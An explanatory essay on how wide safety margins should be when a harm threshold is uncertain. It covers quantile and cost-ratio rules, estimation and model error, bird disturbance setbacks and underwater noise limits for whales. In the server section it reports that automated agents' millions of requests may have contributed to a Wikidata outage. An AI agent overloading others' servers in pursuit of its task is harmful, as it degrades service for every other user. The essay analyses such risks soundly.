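# How Wide an AI Agent's Safety Margin Should Be When the Harm Threshold Is Uncertain

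## What a safety margin is and how uncertainty sets its width

A safety margin is the gap people deliberately leave between the level at which they act and their best estimate of the level at which harm begins. Engineers leave one when they rate a bridge for less than the load they expect would break it, and regulators leave one when they keep a crop sprayer some distance from the neighbour's field. They leave this gap because they don't know exactly where harm begins. If they did, they could go right up to that point. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking actions with little step-by-step supervision, face the same problem whenever an action is harmless in small amounts and harmful in large ones.

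Suppose an agent has to download a large set of records from a server that another organisation runs. The more requests it sends per second, the sooner it finishes, but above some load the server stops answering anybody. That load is the harm threshold, T, the level of an action at which harm begins. The agent does not know T, so it can only describe it with a probability distribution. The dose is how much of the harmful thing reaches what needs protection, here the requests per second that arrive at the server. Risk tolerance, α, is the chance or rate of harm that the decision-maker accepts. A margin that is a distance on the ground, or a cut in a quantity such as a catch of fish, is usually called a buffer.

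Servers do fail this way. In May 2026, automated scrapers overloaded the public query service of Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia. The engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), records timeouts for a large share of users over several days. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation later found that OpenAI's agents had sent its sites millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to the outage.

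### The quantile rule

Say the operator of the agent accepts a 5% chance of breaking the server. The agent should then send at the highest level a for which the probability that T lies below a is no more than 5%. In general:

P(T < a) ≤ α

This is the quantile rule, because the largest such a is the α-quantile of the distribution of T. Fisheries managers use the same rule to set catch limits and write P* for α.

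To get a number out of it, the agent needs a shape for the distribution. The lognormal is a common choice for a quantity that cannot be negative and that people know only to within a factor ("half that, or maybe double"). It means that the logarithm of T follows a normal bell curve. Call the median of T m, and the standard deviation of its logarithm σ. Then P(T < a) = Φ((ln a − ln m) / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to α and solving for a gives

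a = m × exp(z_α × σ)

where z_α is the normal quantile of α, the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction α of the area to its left. For α = 5% it is −1.645.

Suppose the median of T is 100 requests per second. With σ = 0.5, T has a 95% probability of being between about 38 and 266, and the agent may send 100 × exp(−0.82), or about 44, requests per second. With σ = 1, the 95% range is 14 to 710 and the agent may send about 19. The best estimate of T is the same in both cases, but the greater uncertainty widens the safety margin from 56 requests per second to 81. Because σ is in the exponent, doubling it squares the fraction of the median that the agent may send, from 0.44 to 0.19.

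| Risk tolerance α | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66 | 44 | 19 |
| 1% | 56 | 31 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 21 | 4.5 |

A strict tolerance slows the agent fairly little if it knows the threshold well. Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 0.1% reduces the agent's speed by less than a third at σ = 0.25, but by more than three quarters at σ = 1.

The operator also has to specify whether α applies to each server or to the whole job. An agent that accepts a 5% chance of breaking each of a hundred different servers should expect to break about five of them, and it will almost certainly break at least one. To keep the chance of any breakage across the whole job to 5%, the operator needs a far smaller α per server.

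### Where the risk tolerance comes from

Often someone chooses the acceptable probability of failure directly. *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2010) mentions Dutch coastal defences, built for a yearly chance of flooding between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000, and European solvency rules, which allow an insurer a 0.5% chance of insolvency per year.

There is also a way to derive α from costs. Suppose every request per second above the threshold costs c_over, and every request per second of harmless capacity that the agent leaves unused costs c_under. Now raise a by one small step. With probability P(T < a) the agent is already past the threshold and the step costs c_over more. Otherwise the step recovers c_under of useful work. Raising a pays until the two balance:

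P(T < a) × c_over = (1 − P(T < a)) × c_under

which rearranges to

α = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

If overshoot is 19 times as bad as undershoot, α is 1/20, or 5%. A ratio of 99 gives 1%. If the two are equally bad, α is 50%, which puts the agent at the median with no margin. If leaving capacity unused were the worse mistake, the best level would be above the median. So on this account, uncertainty about T justifies a margin when overshoot is worse than undershoot.

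Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before learning how many people will want one. The algebra is the same, with unknown demand in place of T. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) proves the result by rewriting the expected cost as a constant plus (c_under + c_over) times the integral, from 0 to a, of the cumulative probability minus α. Each extra unit lowers the cost while the cumulative probability is below α and raises it afterwards, so the minimum is at the α-quantile. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) treats the rule as well known. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies it to forecasts for users such as electricity grid operators and traces it to work from 1978.

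The rule also works in reverse if the losses are linear, because choosing an α implies how many times worse a shortfall is than an equal excess. The insurers' 0.5% implies that a shortfall of capital is 199 times as bad as an equal excess. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a tolerance that somebody chose because it was a round number.

### Where the cost ratio stops working

The derivation assumes that each further unit of overshoot does the same damage as the one before, which isn't true of many harms. *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model* (2021) studies losses that grow faster than the size of the miss. If both losses grow with the square of the miss, the best level depends on both how far T might fall from a and on which side. In the server example, with σ = 0.5 and the same 19-to-1 weights, the best level rises from 44 to about 64, at a 19% chance of overload. The margin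 shrinks because the lognormal has a long upper tail, and squaring gives the rare, very large undershoots much more weight. Few operators would think of unused capacity that way. A crash may also do the same damage however small the overshoot was, in which case the best level depends on how steeply the probability of a crash rises near a. The ratio of per-unit losses doesn't determine α in either case.

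Harm can also outlast the overshoot. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles 10 requests per second on average and normally receives 9.5. Clients give up on a request after 9 seconds and retry up to three times. The load jumps to 20 for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5, but the queue is still full 600 seconds later. With about a hundred requests waiting, each one takes longer than 9 seconds, so clients resend requests that the server is still working through, and this keeps the queue full. Cutting the incoming load to 8 clears it quickly. The overshoot has in effect lowered the harm threshold, because a load of 9.5 was safe before the spike but is too much after it. An agent that breaches such a limit therefore can't undo the harm just by returning to its old level.

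Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible, whereas a retry storm ends once someone throttles the traffic. For irreversible harm, c_over has to include everything the loss rules out later, which people can rarely quantify. If they treat c_over as infinite, α goes to zero, and under a lognormal distribution so does the permitted level.

Some harms have no threshold. Without retries, the simulated server is the simplest textbook queue, with an average wait of 1 / (capacity − load). At a capacity of 10 requests per second, the average wait is 0.2 seconds at a load of 5, 0.5 seconds at 8, 1 second at 9 and 2 seconds at 9.5. Every request slows the others slightly, and harm does not begin at any particular load below 10. One can still set a limit, such as an average wait of 1 second, and treat the load that produces it as T. But T then reflects a decision about how much harm is tolerable,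 and more measurement will not reveal a true threshold.

### Why the real risk exceeds the nominal one

So far we have taken the median and σ as given, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Suppose the operator has load-tested ten comparable servers and fits a lognormal to their breaking loads. The resulting median and σ are subject to estimation error, which is the uncertainty about a quantity that remains even if the model used to estimate it is right.

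Estimation error raises the chance of failure on average, because in the tail of the distribution, estimates that are too bold add more failures than estimates that are too timid prevent. Gerrard and Tsanakas calculated the size of this effect for insurers who set aside capital against an uncertain loss. An unknown threshold is the mirror image of that problem, and for a lognormal distribution the same numbers apply. With ten data points, a nominal 1% chance of failure is really 3.2%, and a nominal 0.1% is about 1%. With a hundred points, the nominal 1% becomes 1.17%. The increase depends only on the number of data points and on α, not on the true median or σ, so the operator can calculate it in advance.

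They offer two remedies, which lead to the same true failure rate. One is to aim at a stricter α than the one wanted. The other is to replace the fitted curve with a wider predictive distribution that averages over the parameter values the data allow. In the server example, their formula gives a true chance of overload between 8% and 9% when the operator thinks it is 5%. To get a true 5% from ten servers, the multiplier on σ has to rise from 1.645 to about 2.03. The agent may then send 36 requests per second where it would have sent 44, or 13 where it would have sent 19, a modest reduction that it should accept.

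All this assumes that the family of curves is right. Model error is the uncertainty that comes from the model itself being wrong. Perhaps a minority of servers run on cheap hardware and fail at 5 requests per second, and none of the ten happened to be of that kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to think about it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability given that its argument holds. The full probability is

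P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given a flaw, the risk from a flawed argument alone is one in a million. The true figure is then about a thousand times the reported one. One in a thousand is not a harsh guess at how often arguments fail, since they cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if they received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get.

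For an agent, the chance that the model is wrong matters most when α is small. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the lognormal is the wrong model, and a 20% chance of overload if it is. A nominal tolerance of 5% becomes 5.75%, which hardly matters, but a nominal 0.1% becomes 1.1%, eleven times what the operator thought they had accepted. Sending fewer requests still helps, because it presumably lowers the risk under the wrong model as well, but the lognormal can't be used to estimate by how much. Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument, since both are less likely to be flawed together. The operator can also rely less on an assumed curve by choosing the cut-off directly from labelled past cases. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson compare probabilistic design with the older engineering habit of adding a fixed factor to the maximum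 calculated load. They conclude that the two complement each other, and that the fixed factor remains useful where nobody can supply a meaningful probability.

Even a sound model can fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations the data came from and those in which the agent acts. If the operator tested the ten servers on quiet nights and the agent arrives on a busy Monday, other people's traffic has already used up part of the capacity. Gerrard and Tsanakas explicitly exclude such changes, and most formulas for margins also omit them. Testing on ten thousand quiet nights would nearly eliminate the estimation error but would not correct for Monday's traffic.

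The agent cannot see the breaking load, but it can see response times and error messages. These are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the harm. During the outage, the Wikidata engineers relied on a proxy when they based their first traffic limits on a sample of 1 in every 128 web requests. The outage continued through the weekend despite aggressive limiting. On Monday they read the service's full logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Timeouts returned to normal once they blocked it.

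### Three questions inside one number

A limit of 44 requests per second depends on how uncertain the threshold is, how well the agent controls its own dose, and how much risk is acceptable. We can assess the first with data and the second with engineering, but the third is a value judgement.

Control of the dose deserves more attention than it usually gets. What an agent intends to send and what arrives can differ a good deal. With three automatic retries, one intended request can turn into four, and it does so exactly when the server is struggling. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* makes the general point for buildings: the safety factor is the ratio of resistance to load, and since both vary, the ratio has a distribution of its own and no single value of it means much. If the threshold and the dose are both lognormal and independent, their uncertainties combine as a root of summed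 squares, and the level to aim for becomes

a = m × exp(z_α × √(σ_T² + σ_D²))

where σ_T describes the threshold and σ_D the agent's control. With σ_T = 0.5 and equally loose control, the target falls from 44 to 31. The larger uncertainty dominates. At σ_T = 1, an agent with a σ_D of 0.3 aims for 18, and perfecting its control would only bring it to 19. In that position the effort should go into learning about the server.

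The table also gives 31 for a 1% tolerance with perfect control. So the same published limit can come from a cautious operator with a precise agent or from a more tolerant operator with an imprecise one. The two cases need different repairs if servers keep failing, but nobody can tell them apart from the limit alone.

### Why an infinitely wide margin is no answer

In the linear example with σ = 0.5, count each unused request per second as one unit of loss and each request per second of overshoot as 19. Sending at the best estimate of capacity, 100, has an expected loss of about 314. Sending 44, the best level, has an expected loss of about 77. Sending nothing cannot overload the server, but it wastes all the capacity, which averages 113. That loss is much lower than the loss from ignoring the uncertainty, but still nearly 50% higher than the loss at the best level. Much of the loss from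 sending nothing comes from needless stops, when the agent refuses or asks although the action would have been harmless.

Stopping can also cause damage. When the Wikidata service came under load, its built-in throttle began rejecting requests, including those from the internal program that keeps the index up to date. The index kept falling further behind, even after engineers had cut the outside traffic and timeouts had dropped. The growing lag then triggered a second safeguard that throttled requests to the main Wikidata site, so two safeguards that were each sensible on their own together spread the outage.

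Very large stakes make the temptation stronger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on when warnings of disaster deserve attention, discusses the worry that if tiny probabilities count, a big enough claimed catastrophe would prohibit almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are far from tiny. That may be right about AI, but it doesn't resolve the worry for cases where the probability really is tiny. The essay also remarks that doing nothing is one option among others, which is more useful here. Inaction has its own distribution of outcomes, and if that distribution also contains a catastrophe, an infinite cost on both sides of the ratio leaves α undefined.

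For severe harms, the remaining option is to set α directly, as the Dutch did for their coast, and not rely on the margin alone. *Safe Design* uses the Titanic, which had watertight compartments but too few lifeboats, to show that a better first barrier does not justify a weaker later one. The agent's equivalent of lifeboats is a mechanism that cuts its traffic sharply once responses slow down, however certain it seemed that 44 requests per second was safe.

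## Setback distances for birds

Each bird in a marsh has its own threshold for disturbance, unlike the server in the last section, which had a single unknown breaking point. Some birds let a walker come within a few metres, and others leave while the walker is still far away. Conservation managers deal with this by keeping people at a distance, called a buffer or setback. The dose here is human presence, which weakens with distance. In effect, the managers apply the quantile rule to a population, and α becomes the share of birds they are prepared to disturb.

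### From an approach to a buffer

To measure these distances, a field worker picks out a bird from far off, walks straight towards it at a steady pace and records how far away they are when it reacts. Alert distance is the distance at which the bird stops what it was doing to watch, typically with its head up. Flight initiation distance, or flight distance, is the distance at which it leaves. Both are proxies for harm. Alert distance is the safer basis for a buffer because birds become alert before they leave, but alertness is hard to see, so most of the data are flight distances. *AvianBuffer* (Guay, van Dongen and colleagues, 2016) describes an online tool built on 9,190 flight distances from 251 Australian species.

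The average flight distance is too short to use as a buffer. Husby (2025), in *Recommendations on How to Use Flight Initiation Distance Data in Birds*, approached 1,075 flocks of waterbirds in central Norway and found that waders fled at about 50 m on average. A person who stayed 50 m away would still scare off nearly 40% of them. Managers therefore use a high percentile of flight distances, usually the 95th, and often add extra distance because birds become alert before they flee.

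One set of data shows how much the choice of rule matters. Whitfield and Rae, in *Human disturbance of breeding Wood Sandpipers Tringa glareola*, walked up to 27 sandpipers that were standing guard over young chicks in northern Norway. The guards flew at 59 m on average, with a standard deviation of 21 m. Applying the usual rules to those birds gives:

| Rule | Buffer |
|---|---|
| Average flight distance | 59 m |
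| 95th percentile of flight distance | 94 m |
| Mean plus 1.645 standard deviations | 94 m |
| 95th percentile plus a fixed 130 to 170 feet | 134–146 m |
| Twice the 90th percentile | 160 m |
| Twice the 95th percentile | 188 m |

The 1.645 is the same normal quantile as in the server example, so the formula should match the raw percentile when flight distances follow a bell curve, which they often don't. Guay and colleagues found that the formula gave a higher figure than the raw percentile for 61% of their species, and a much higher one for species with few records. They chose the formula for the tool because they preferred a modest overestimate to the risk of an underestimate.

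The fixed addition comes from the US Forest Service's *Flight Initiation Distance Buffers*, a guideline for planning trails. Doubling is based on a pattern that researchers first noticed in galahs, an Australian cockatoo, and then in three other species. Flight distance was about 0.44 of alert distance, so alert distance was a little more than twice flight distance.

Whitfield and Rae tested whether the doubling rule held for sandpipers. A sandpiper on guard is always alert, so they could not observe when it became alert. They first used the distance at which the guard first called in alarm, but flight distance was about 0.8 of that, which doesn't fit the rule. They then assumed that the call alerted the guard's partner, hidden in the vegetation, and measured how far the walker was from the partner at that moment. With this measure, the ratio was 0.5, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 0.6. This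 supports the rule only weakly, because the result comes from 14 birds and depends on a guess about when the hidden partner noticed the walker.

They chose a setback of 160 m, twice the 90th percentile. Five published formulas gave distances from 94 to 218 m when applied to their data. Observing more sandpipers wouldn't have narrowed that range much, because it comes from disagreement between the formulas, which is model error. The shortcut of predicting alert distance from body weight did far worse, giving 16 to 18 m for a bird that took flight at 59 m on average.

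### The Latham's snipe study

Latham's snipe is a well-camouflaged wader that breeds in Japan and spends the rest of the year in Australia, often in wetlands on the edge of towns. Australia lists it as vulnerable, and developers who want to build beside its marshes need a setback distance, but until recently none existed. In *Estimating setback distances for a threatened, cryptic, data-sparse migratory shorebird*, Hansen, Honan and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate one from 1,529 flight distances that observers, many of them volunteers, had recorded at 20 sites.

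The observers walked slowly through the vegetation, pausing occasionally because snipe tend to flush when a walker stops, and estimated by eye how far away each bird was when it flushed. The average distance was about 23 m. The 95th percentile was 50.0 m, and the mean-plus-1.645 formula gave 49.3 m.

An earlier sample of eight snipe had put the 95th percentile at 25.9 m, about half as far. Small samples tend to underestimate it. In about two-thirds of samples of eight, every bird will flee at a distance shorter than the true 95th percentile (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66). When Guay and colleagues drew small samples from nine well-studied species, their estimates of the 95th percentile were too low on average until they had about 20 records. Even with 20 birds, there is a 36% chance that none reaches the true 95th percentile, and it takes 59 birds to bring that chance below 5%. The eight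 snipe may also have lived in a different sort of marsh, so sample size may not explain the whole gap.

Snipe in thick cover are almost impossible to watch before they fly, so Hansen and colleagues used two regressions to infer alert distance from flight distance. The first used the eight earlier birds, for which both distances had been recorded. Its slope was 1.1, which would mean that a snipe becomes alert only just before it flies. The second used eight related species, such as godwits and curlews, and had a slope of 1.4. Simply multiplying the 50 m by these slopes gives alert distances of about 55 m and 70 m, whereas the doubling rule would give 100 m.

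The paper bases its advice on the related species, because eight snipe were too few and the regression would have had to extrapolate far beyond the distances those birds covered. This was surely the better choice, but the cross-species line also has only eight points, although each represents a species with between 13 and 180 records. The paper also notes that snipe live in different habitats from most other migratory shorebirds.

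To allow for differences between sites and observers, they resampled the flight distances at random 10,000 times (a bootstrap), keeping the records grouped by site and observer, and converted each sample into an alert distance. One percentile formula gave a middle estimate of 56 m, an 80% limit of 76 m and a 95% limit of 108 m. The other gave 62, 81 and 95 m. From these results they recommended a minimum buffer of 75 to 110 m and left managers to choose a distance within that range according to their risk tolerance.

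According to the abstract, such buffers would prevent 80 to 95% of vigilance responses, but in the results the same percentages are confidence limits on an estimated alert distance. The estimate starts from a 95th percentile of flight distances, and the limits seem mainly to reflect how much that percentile varies between sites and observers. On this reading, 75 m would cover about 95% of birds at a typical site, and the extra 35 m is for the shyest ones. The site estimates fit this, ranging from 13 m at Burton's Reserve to 108 m at Fox and Pub Lakes, where the saltmarsh is low and a snipe can see people coming. If the regression holds, a uniform 110 m buffer is about right for Fox and Pub Lakes but about eight times wider than needed at Burton's Reserve.

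Some of the variation in recorded flight distances came from the observers rather than the snipe. In the statistical model, observer identity and site had about equal effects per fitted difference (7.7 and 6.3). The total test statistic was larger for observers (254.5, against 56.4 for sites) mainly because the model fitted 33 differences between observers and only 9 between sites. At nine of the 20 sites, a single person or team made all the records, so the data cannot fully separate a shy population from an observer who overestimates distances. Guay and colleagues report that trained researchers measure flight distance consistently. Laser rangefinders would probably allow a narrower snipe buffer at the same risk to the birds, but Hansen and colleagues say that few of the volunteers had the equipment or the time.

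### Borrowing a distance from somewhere else

Most managers have no measurements from their own site and have to rely on distances published for other sites. Blumstein, Anthony and colleagues (2003), in *Testing a key assumption of wildlife buffer zones*, examined whether this is reasonable. They approached eight species of shorebird at six sites around Botany Bay, near Sydney, ranging from busy urban shores to national park. Flight distance varied with both species and site, but they found no significant interaction between the two, meaning that species that were relatively flighty at one site were relatively flighty at the others. They concluded that managers can use published distances as guidelines if they are somewhat conservative.

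Husby disagrees. He accepts that shy species stay shy from place to place, but thinks managers should measure distances at each site and use distances from other sites only when they can't. The Botany Bay result supports him more than it first appears to, because the distances changed with the site even though the ranking of species was consistent. A manager can use the ranking to decide which species needs the wider buffer, but needs a distance in metres to place the fence.

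He also suggests replacing the single distance with a curve showing what share of flocks flee at each distance. A manager could then choose a risk tolerance first and read the buffer off the curve. In his data, a tolerance of 20% gave a buffer of about 75 m for waders and gulls, 120 to 140 m for diving ducks and mergansers, and 190 to 270 m for swans, geese and dabbling ducks.

The distance at which a bird flees from people also changes over its year. A wood sandpiper on eggs stays put until a person is within 5 or 10 m, but flies up at 59 m when it has chicks. Each summer, after breeding, roseate and common terns gather on Cape Cod beaches full of holidaymakers to build up reserves for migration. Existing recommended setbacks for the two species ranged from 140 to 200 m, but Althouse, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Response Distances to Develop Buffer Zones for Staging Terns*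 that nobody had worked them out for this stage.

They chose their tolerance, α, in an unusual way. They recorded how flocks reacted to pedestrians and to small shorebirds, which neither eat terns nor rob them. About 96% of terns ignored the shorebirds. They then estimated the distance at which people caused no more reaction than the shorebirds did, which was about 100 m. This choice of α has a justification that a round 5% lacks, because it limits human disturbance to a level the terns already experience from harmless birds.

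The 100 m figure is less well supported than the method behind it. Smaller flocks were more sensitive. With pedestrians at 65 m, about 10% of a flock of 350 flew up, compared with 5% of a flock of 1,625. The observers had to work inside the area they were studying because they could not reliably record behaviour from more than 120 m away, and flocks began reacting to some disturbances well beyond that. They also did not measure nesting terns for comparison. The older 140 m figure comes from work on disturbance by boats, so some of the difference between the two figures may be due to the type of disturbance rather than the season.

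For some species, there are no published disturbance distances to use. Ruddock and Whitfield (2007), in *A Review of Disturbance Distances in Selected Bird Species*, looked for measurements on 26 species that breed in Scotland. They found comparable field data for six, all of them flight distances. Foresters had been using recommended "safe working distances" for several species, with no source given. For wood sandpipers these were 200 m with chicks, 400 m during incubation and 600 m during nest building. If flight distance is the guide, the distance should be larger with chicks than during incubation. Several European countries had written buffers around white-tailed eagle nests into law, although nobody had published a flight or alert distance for the species.

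To fill the gap, Ruddock and Whitfield surveyed 89 experienced field workers, who gave 1,083 opinions on how close a walker could get to each species. The review reports the distance that covered 90% of opinions on alertness. Because the survey asked for the distance at which birds typically react, the spread in the answers reflects disagreement about the typical bird rather than variation among birds. If every expert had agreed on 100 m, the 90% figure would also have been 100 m, and about half the birds might still have reacted further out. Ruddock and Whitfield call the results preliminary and ask for field studies to check them.

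### When the bird stays put

Every rule so far treats a bird's reaction as a stand-in for harm. Conservationists are concerned about birds starving, losing their chicks or dying early, and an approach experiment doesn't measure any of these.

A bird that lets people come close may be used to them. Goodship and Furness (2022), in *Disturbance Distances Review*, describe goosanders, a fish-eating duck, that come within a few metres of people who feed them at a Glasgow nature reserve. On salmon rivers where people shoot them, goosanders fly off as soon as somebody appears more than 100 m away. But a population can also be tame because the shy birds have left, and Guay and colleagues warn that this, rather than learning, may explain short flight distances.

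A bird that stays when people approach may have nowhere better to go. In *Why behavioural responses may not reflect the population consequences of human disturbance*, Gill, Norris and Sutherland object to treating the species that flee most readily as the ones most in need of protection. Leaving uses energy and feeding time. A well-fed bird with another good mudflat nearby can leave early, but a hungry bird with no alternative has to stay despite the risk. Beale and Monaghan (2004) tested this idea on turnstones, small waders of rocky shores, in *Behavioural responses to human disturbance*. Birds given extra food for three days reacted more strongly to a standard disturbance than birds given none, so the birds in better condition looked more vulnerable.

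Setting buffers by flight distance is biased, because it gives the least room to the birds that would be harmed most by moving. Goodship and Furness give the example of severe frost, when waders and waterfowl let people come much closer while the damage from each disturbance probably grows. Similarly, doubling the flight distance of a sandpiper on eggs would put walkers 20 m from the nest, so Whitfield and Rae use, all season, the distances for birds with chicks. Stillman and Goss-Custard (2002), in *Seasonal changes in the response of oystercatchers Haematopus ostralegus to human disturbance*, recommend measuring how easily birds are meeting their needs as well as how they react. They would give priority to species that flee readily even though they have to feed for most of the day.

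The proxy can also overstate harm. *Variability in the area, energy and time costs of wintering waders* reports an experiment on the Wash, a large estuary in eastern England. The birds fled, but each flight used little energy compared with a day's needs, and disturbances were too rare to reduce feeding time much. In BOU's summary of the work, *Low costs of individual responses to disturbance suggest no significant impact*, the researchers suggest that sites as large as the Wash may need no buffers. It is still unclear how much disturbance a wader can tolerate. Husby cites one estimate that ten forced flights a day raise energy use by 4.5 to 7.8%, which might be enough to affect survival, and another that it takes 100 to 300 disturbances a day to reduce feeding time by a tenth.

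Managers keep using behaviour partly because they have little else. *Understanding the population consequences of disturbance* notes that permit decisions have strict deadlines and that the data for tracing long-term effects are often missing. Blumstein (2005) concedes that flight distance may not reflect what happens to a population, but argues that some decisions are about behaviour itself, such as how to lay out a reserve so that visitors see as many species as possible. This is a better reason, and it seems right. Flight distance is a good guide to whether birds will still be on the mudflat when people walk past, even though it is a bad guide to which species will suffer most.

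### Ranges in place of single distances

NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency, now publishes disturbance distances as ranges. Its *Disturbance Distances in selected Scottish Bird Species*, which replaced the 2007 review, gives 150 to 300 m for breeding wood sandpipers, 750 to 1,000 m for breeding golden eagles and 10 to 50 m for crested tits. Many species have separate ranges for the breeding season and the rest of the year. The guidance does not distinguish between walkers, vehicles and other sources of disturbance, because their distances overlap too much.

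The data behind the guidance are still sparse. Goodship and Furness's report, on which it is based, covers 65 species and lists 23 as data gaps, generally with no more than one measured response to a person on foot. One of these is the white-tailed eagle, whose buffer range is 250 to 500 m. Goodship and Furness insist that flight and alert distances are measurements, whereas buffers are policy decisions that must also account for a species' rarity and the other threats it faces.

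People given a range of distances could easily pick the lower end, so NatureScot makes the upper limit the default unless someone can demonstrate that a shorter distance is sufficient. Its stated reason is that visible alarm is an imperfect proxy for disturbance, since a bird's heart rate can rise before it shows any outward sign. The default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go closer, which gives them a reason to collect site data. Poorly studied species also get the wide buffer without anyone having to estimate a probability.

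NatureScot accepts known habituation as one reason for a lower buffer, along with the type and duration of the activity and the terrain. The weak point is what counts as evidence of habituation. A developer could show that the local birds calmly let walkers approach to 50 m, but hungry birds in a hard frost would also let walkers get that close.

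## Underwater noise limits for whales

A bird's flight distance is already in metres, so a manager can use it directly to set a buffer. Regulators of underwater noise start from a limit on the sound that reaches the animal, and have to calculate how far from the source the sound falls to that limit. Small errors in the limit become large errors in the distance. This mattered most for beaked whales, a family of deep divers that react to sound at levels far below those US regulators had assumed.

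### From decibels to kilometres

The level of a sound in decibels (dB) is 20 × log10(p / p0), where p is its pressure and p0 is a reference pressure, 1 micropascal in water. Adding 20 dB multiplies the pressure by ten, and adding 6 dB roughly doubles it. Levels in air use a different reference pressure, so underwater levels aren't comparable with the figures for traffic or aircraft. The source level is the level 1 m from the source. The dose is the received level, which is the level at the animal.

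In open water, sound spreads over an ever larger sphere, and this spreading costs 20 × log10(r) decibels at a distance of r metres:

received level = source level − 20 × log10(r)

Setting the received level equal to a limit L and solving for r gives the buffer:

r = 10^((source level − L) / 20)

With a source level of 220 dB and a limit of 160 dB, the sound has to drop by 60 dB, which takes 1 km. With a limit of 140 dB, it has to drop by 80 dB, which takes 10 km. The buffer is then ten times as wide and covers a hundred times the area.

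This happens because the dose-distance curve is steep near the source and shallow further out. At 100 m, moving about 12 m further away lowers the level by 1 dB. At 10 km, the same reduction takes about 1.2 km. For any type of harm, a small error in the threshold produces an error in the buffer roughly equal to the threshold error divided by the slope of the curve. If the dose dropped to zero at a certain distance, nobody would need to know the threshold precisely.

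Suppose the threshold in decibels follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 dB. Under the quantile rule, a 5% risk tolerance puts the limit 16 dB below the median, which makes the buffer 6.6 times as wide as it would be with the limit at the median.

Seawater also absorbs some sound. Tyack and Thomas (2019), in *Using dose–response functions to improve calculations of the impact of anthropogenic noise*, use 0.185 dB per kilometre for a 3 kHz sonar. At that rate, the 10 km buffer would shrink to about 8.4 km. They point out that navies have worked hard to model how sound travels because their sonars depend on it. The larger uncertainties are usually about where the animals are and how they respond.

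### Two kinds of limit

US law prohibits harming or harassing marine mammals without authorisation, and separates injury from disturbance. The current figures are in the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Summary of Recommended Marine Mammal Protection Act Acoustic Thresholds* (2025), whose use is not mandatory. The injury criteria add up the sound energy an animal receives over 24 hours, adjusted for how well its group hears each frequency:

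| Hearing group | Injury from impulsive sound (e.g. airguns) | Injury from other sound (e.g. drilling) |
|---|---|---|
| Baleen whales | 183 dB | 197 dB |
| Dolphins and most toothed whales, including killer and beaked whales | 193 dB | 201 dB |
| Porpoises and a few others | 159 dB | 181 dB |

Impulsive sounds also have a limit on peak pressure. The disturbance limits for every species underwater are 120 dB for continuous sound and 160 dB for impulsive or intermittent sound. These two limits don't apply to explosions.

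For a single one-second ping from the 220 dB source, the 201 dB injury criterion gives a radius of about 9 m, without adjusting for the whale's hearing. A hundred such pings raise the total energy by 20 dB and extend the radius to about 90 m, if the whale stays at the same distance. The 160 dB disturbance criterion gives a radius of 1 km.

The disturbance limits draw heavily on experiments with grey whales in the 1980s, which Tyack and Thomas describe. Half of the migrating whales avoided continuous industrial noise at 120 dB, and regulators adopted that level. With airguns, half avoided the sound at 170 dB and a tenth at 164 dB, yet the limit is 160 dB, possibly because other species had reacted at lower levels. Judging by these whales, half the animals exposed at the limit for continuous noise would respond, compared with fewer than a tenth at the limit for airguns. The limits therefore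 imply very different risk tolerances, which isn't apparent from the decibel figures alone.

The experimenters chose the 50% point because their data did not pin down the usual 95% level. The 50% point is a sensible way to report an experiment but a poor protective limit. A few decibels can matter a lot in workplaces, where workers exposed at a US limit of 90 dB (on a scale for human hearing) have a 25% excess risk of hearing loss over a working life, compared with 8% at the recommended limit of 85 dB.

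### Replacing the cut-off with a curve

Under a single cut-off, all animals that receive noise above a set level count as disturbed, and no others do. A dose-response curve instead gives the probability that an animal responds at each received level. The two methods give very different estimates of how many animals are disturbed, because there is much more sea far from the source, where the noise is weaker, than near it.

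Tyack and Thomas demonstrate this with a curve from eight sonar experiments on killer whales. On that curve, the probability of a response is 50% at 141 dB and 10% at 100 dB. The sound from a 210 dB sonar falls to those levels at 2.7 km and 71 km. Tyack and Thomas assume an even density of one whale per square kilometre, so a cut-off at 141 dB gives a count of 23 whales, all those within 2.7 km. To use the whole curve, they divide the sea into 10,000 thin rings, multiply the number of whales in each ring by the probability of a response there, and add up the results. The total is 6,437 whales, 280 times as many as with the cut-off.

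Regulators who want a single threshold can still derive one. Tyack and Thomas find the radius at which the number of whales responding outside it equals the number not responding inside it. In the example this is 45 km, where the received level is 109 dB. Using 109 dB as a cut-off gives the right total of responding whales, but only for that source, that stretch of water and that distribution of whales.

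The estimate of 6,437 is very uncertain. Its 95% interval is 733 to 20,111, and that allows only for uncertainty in the curve. Most of the total comes from distant whales with a low probability of responding, where experiments have the least data. The calculation also assumes that some whales respond to sounds as quiet as 60 dB, near the limit of their hearing, at distances of up to 240 km. But even the bottom of the interval is more than thirty times the 23 given by the cut-off, so the case against using the 50% point still holds.

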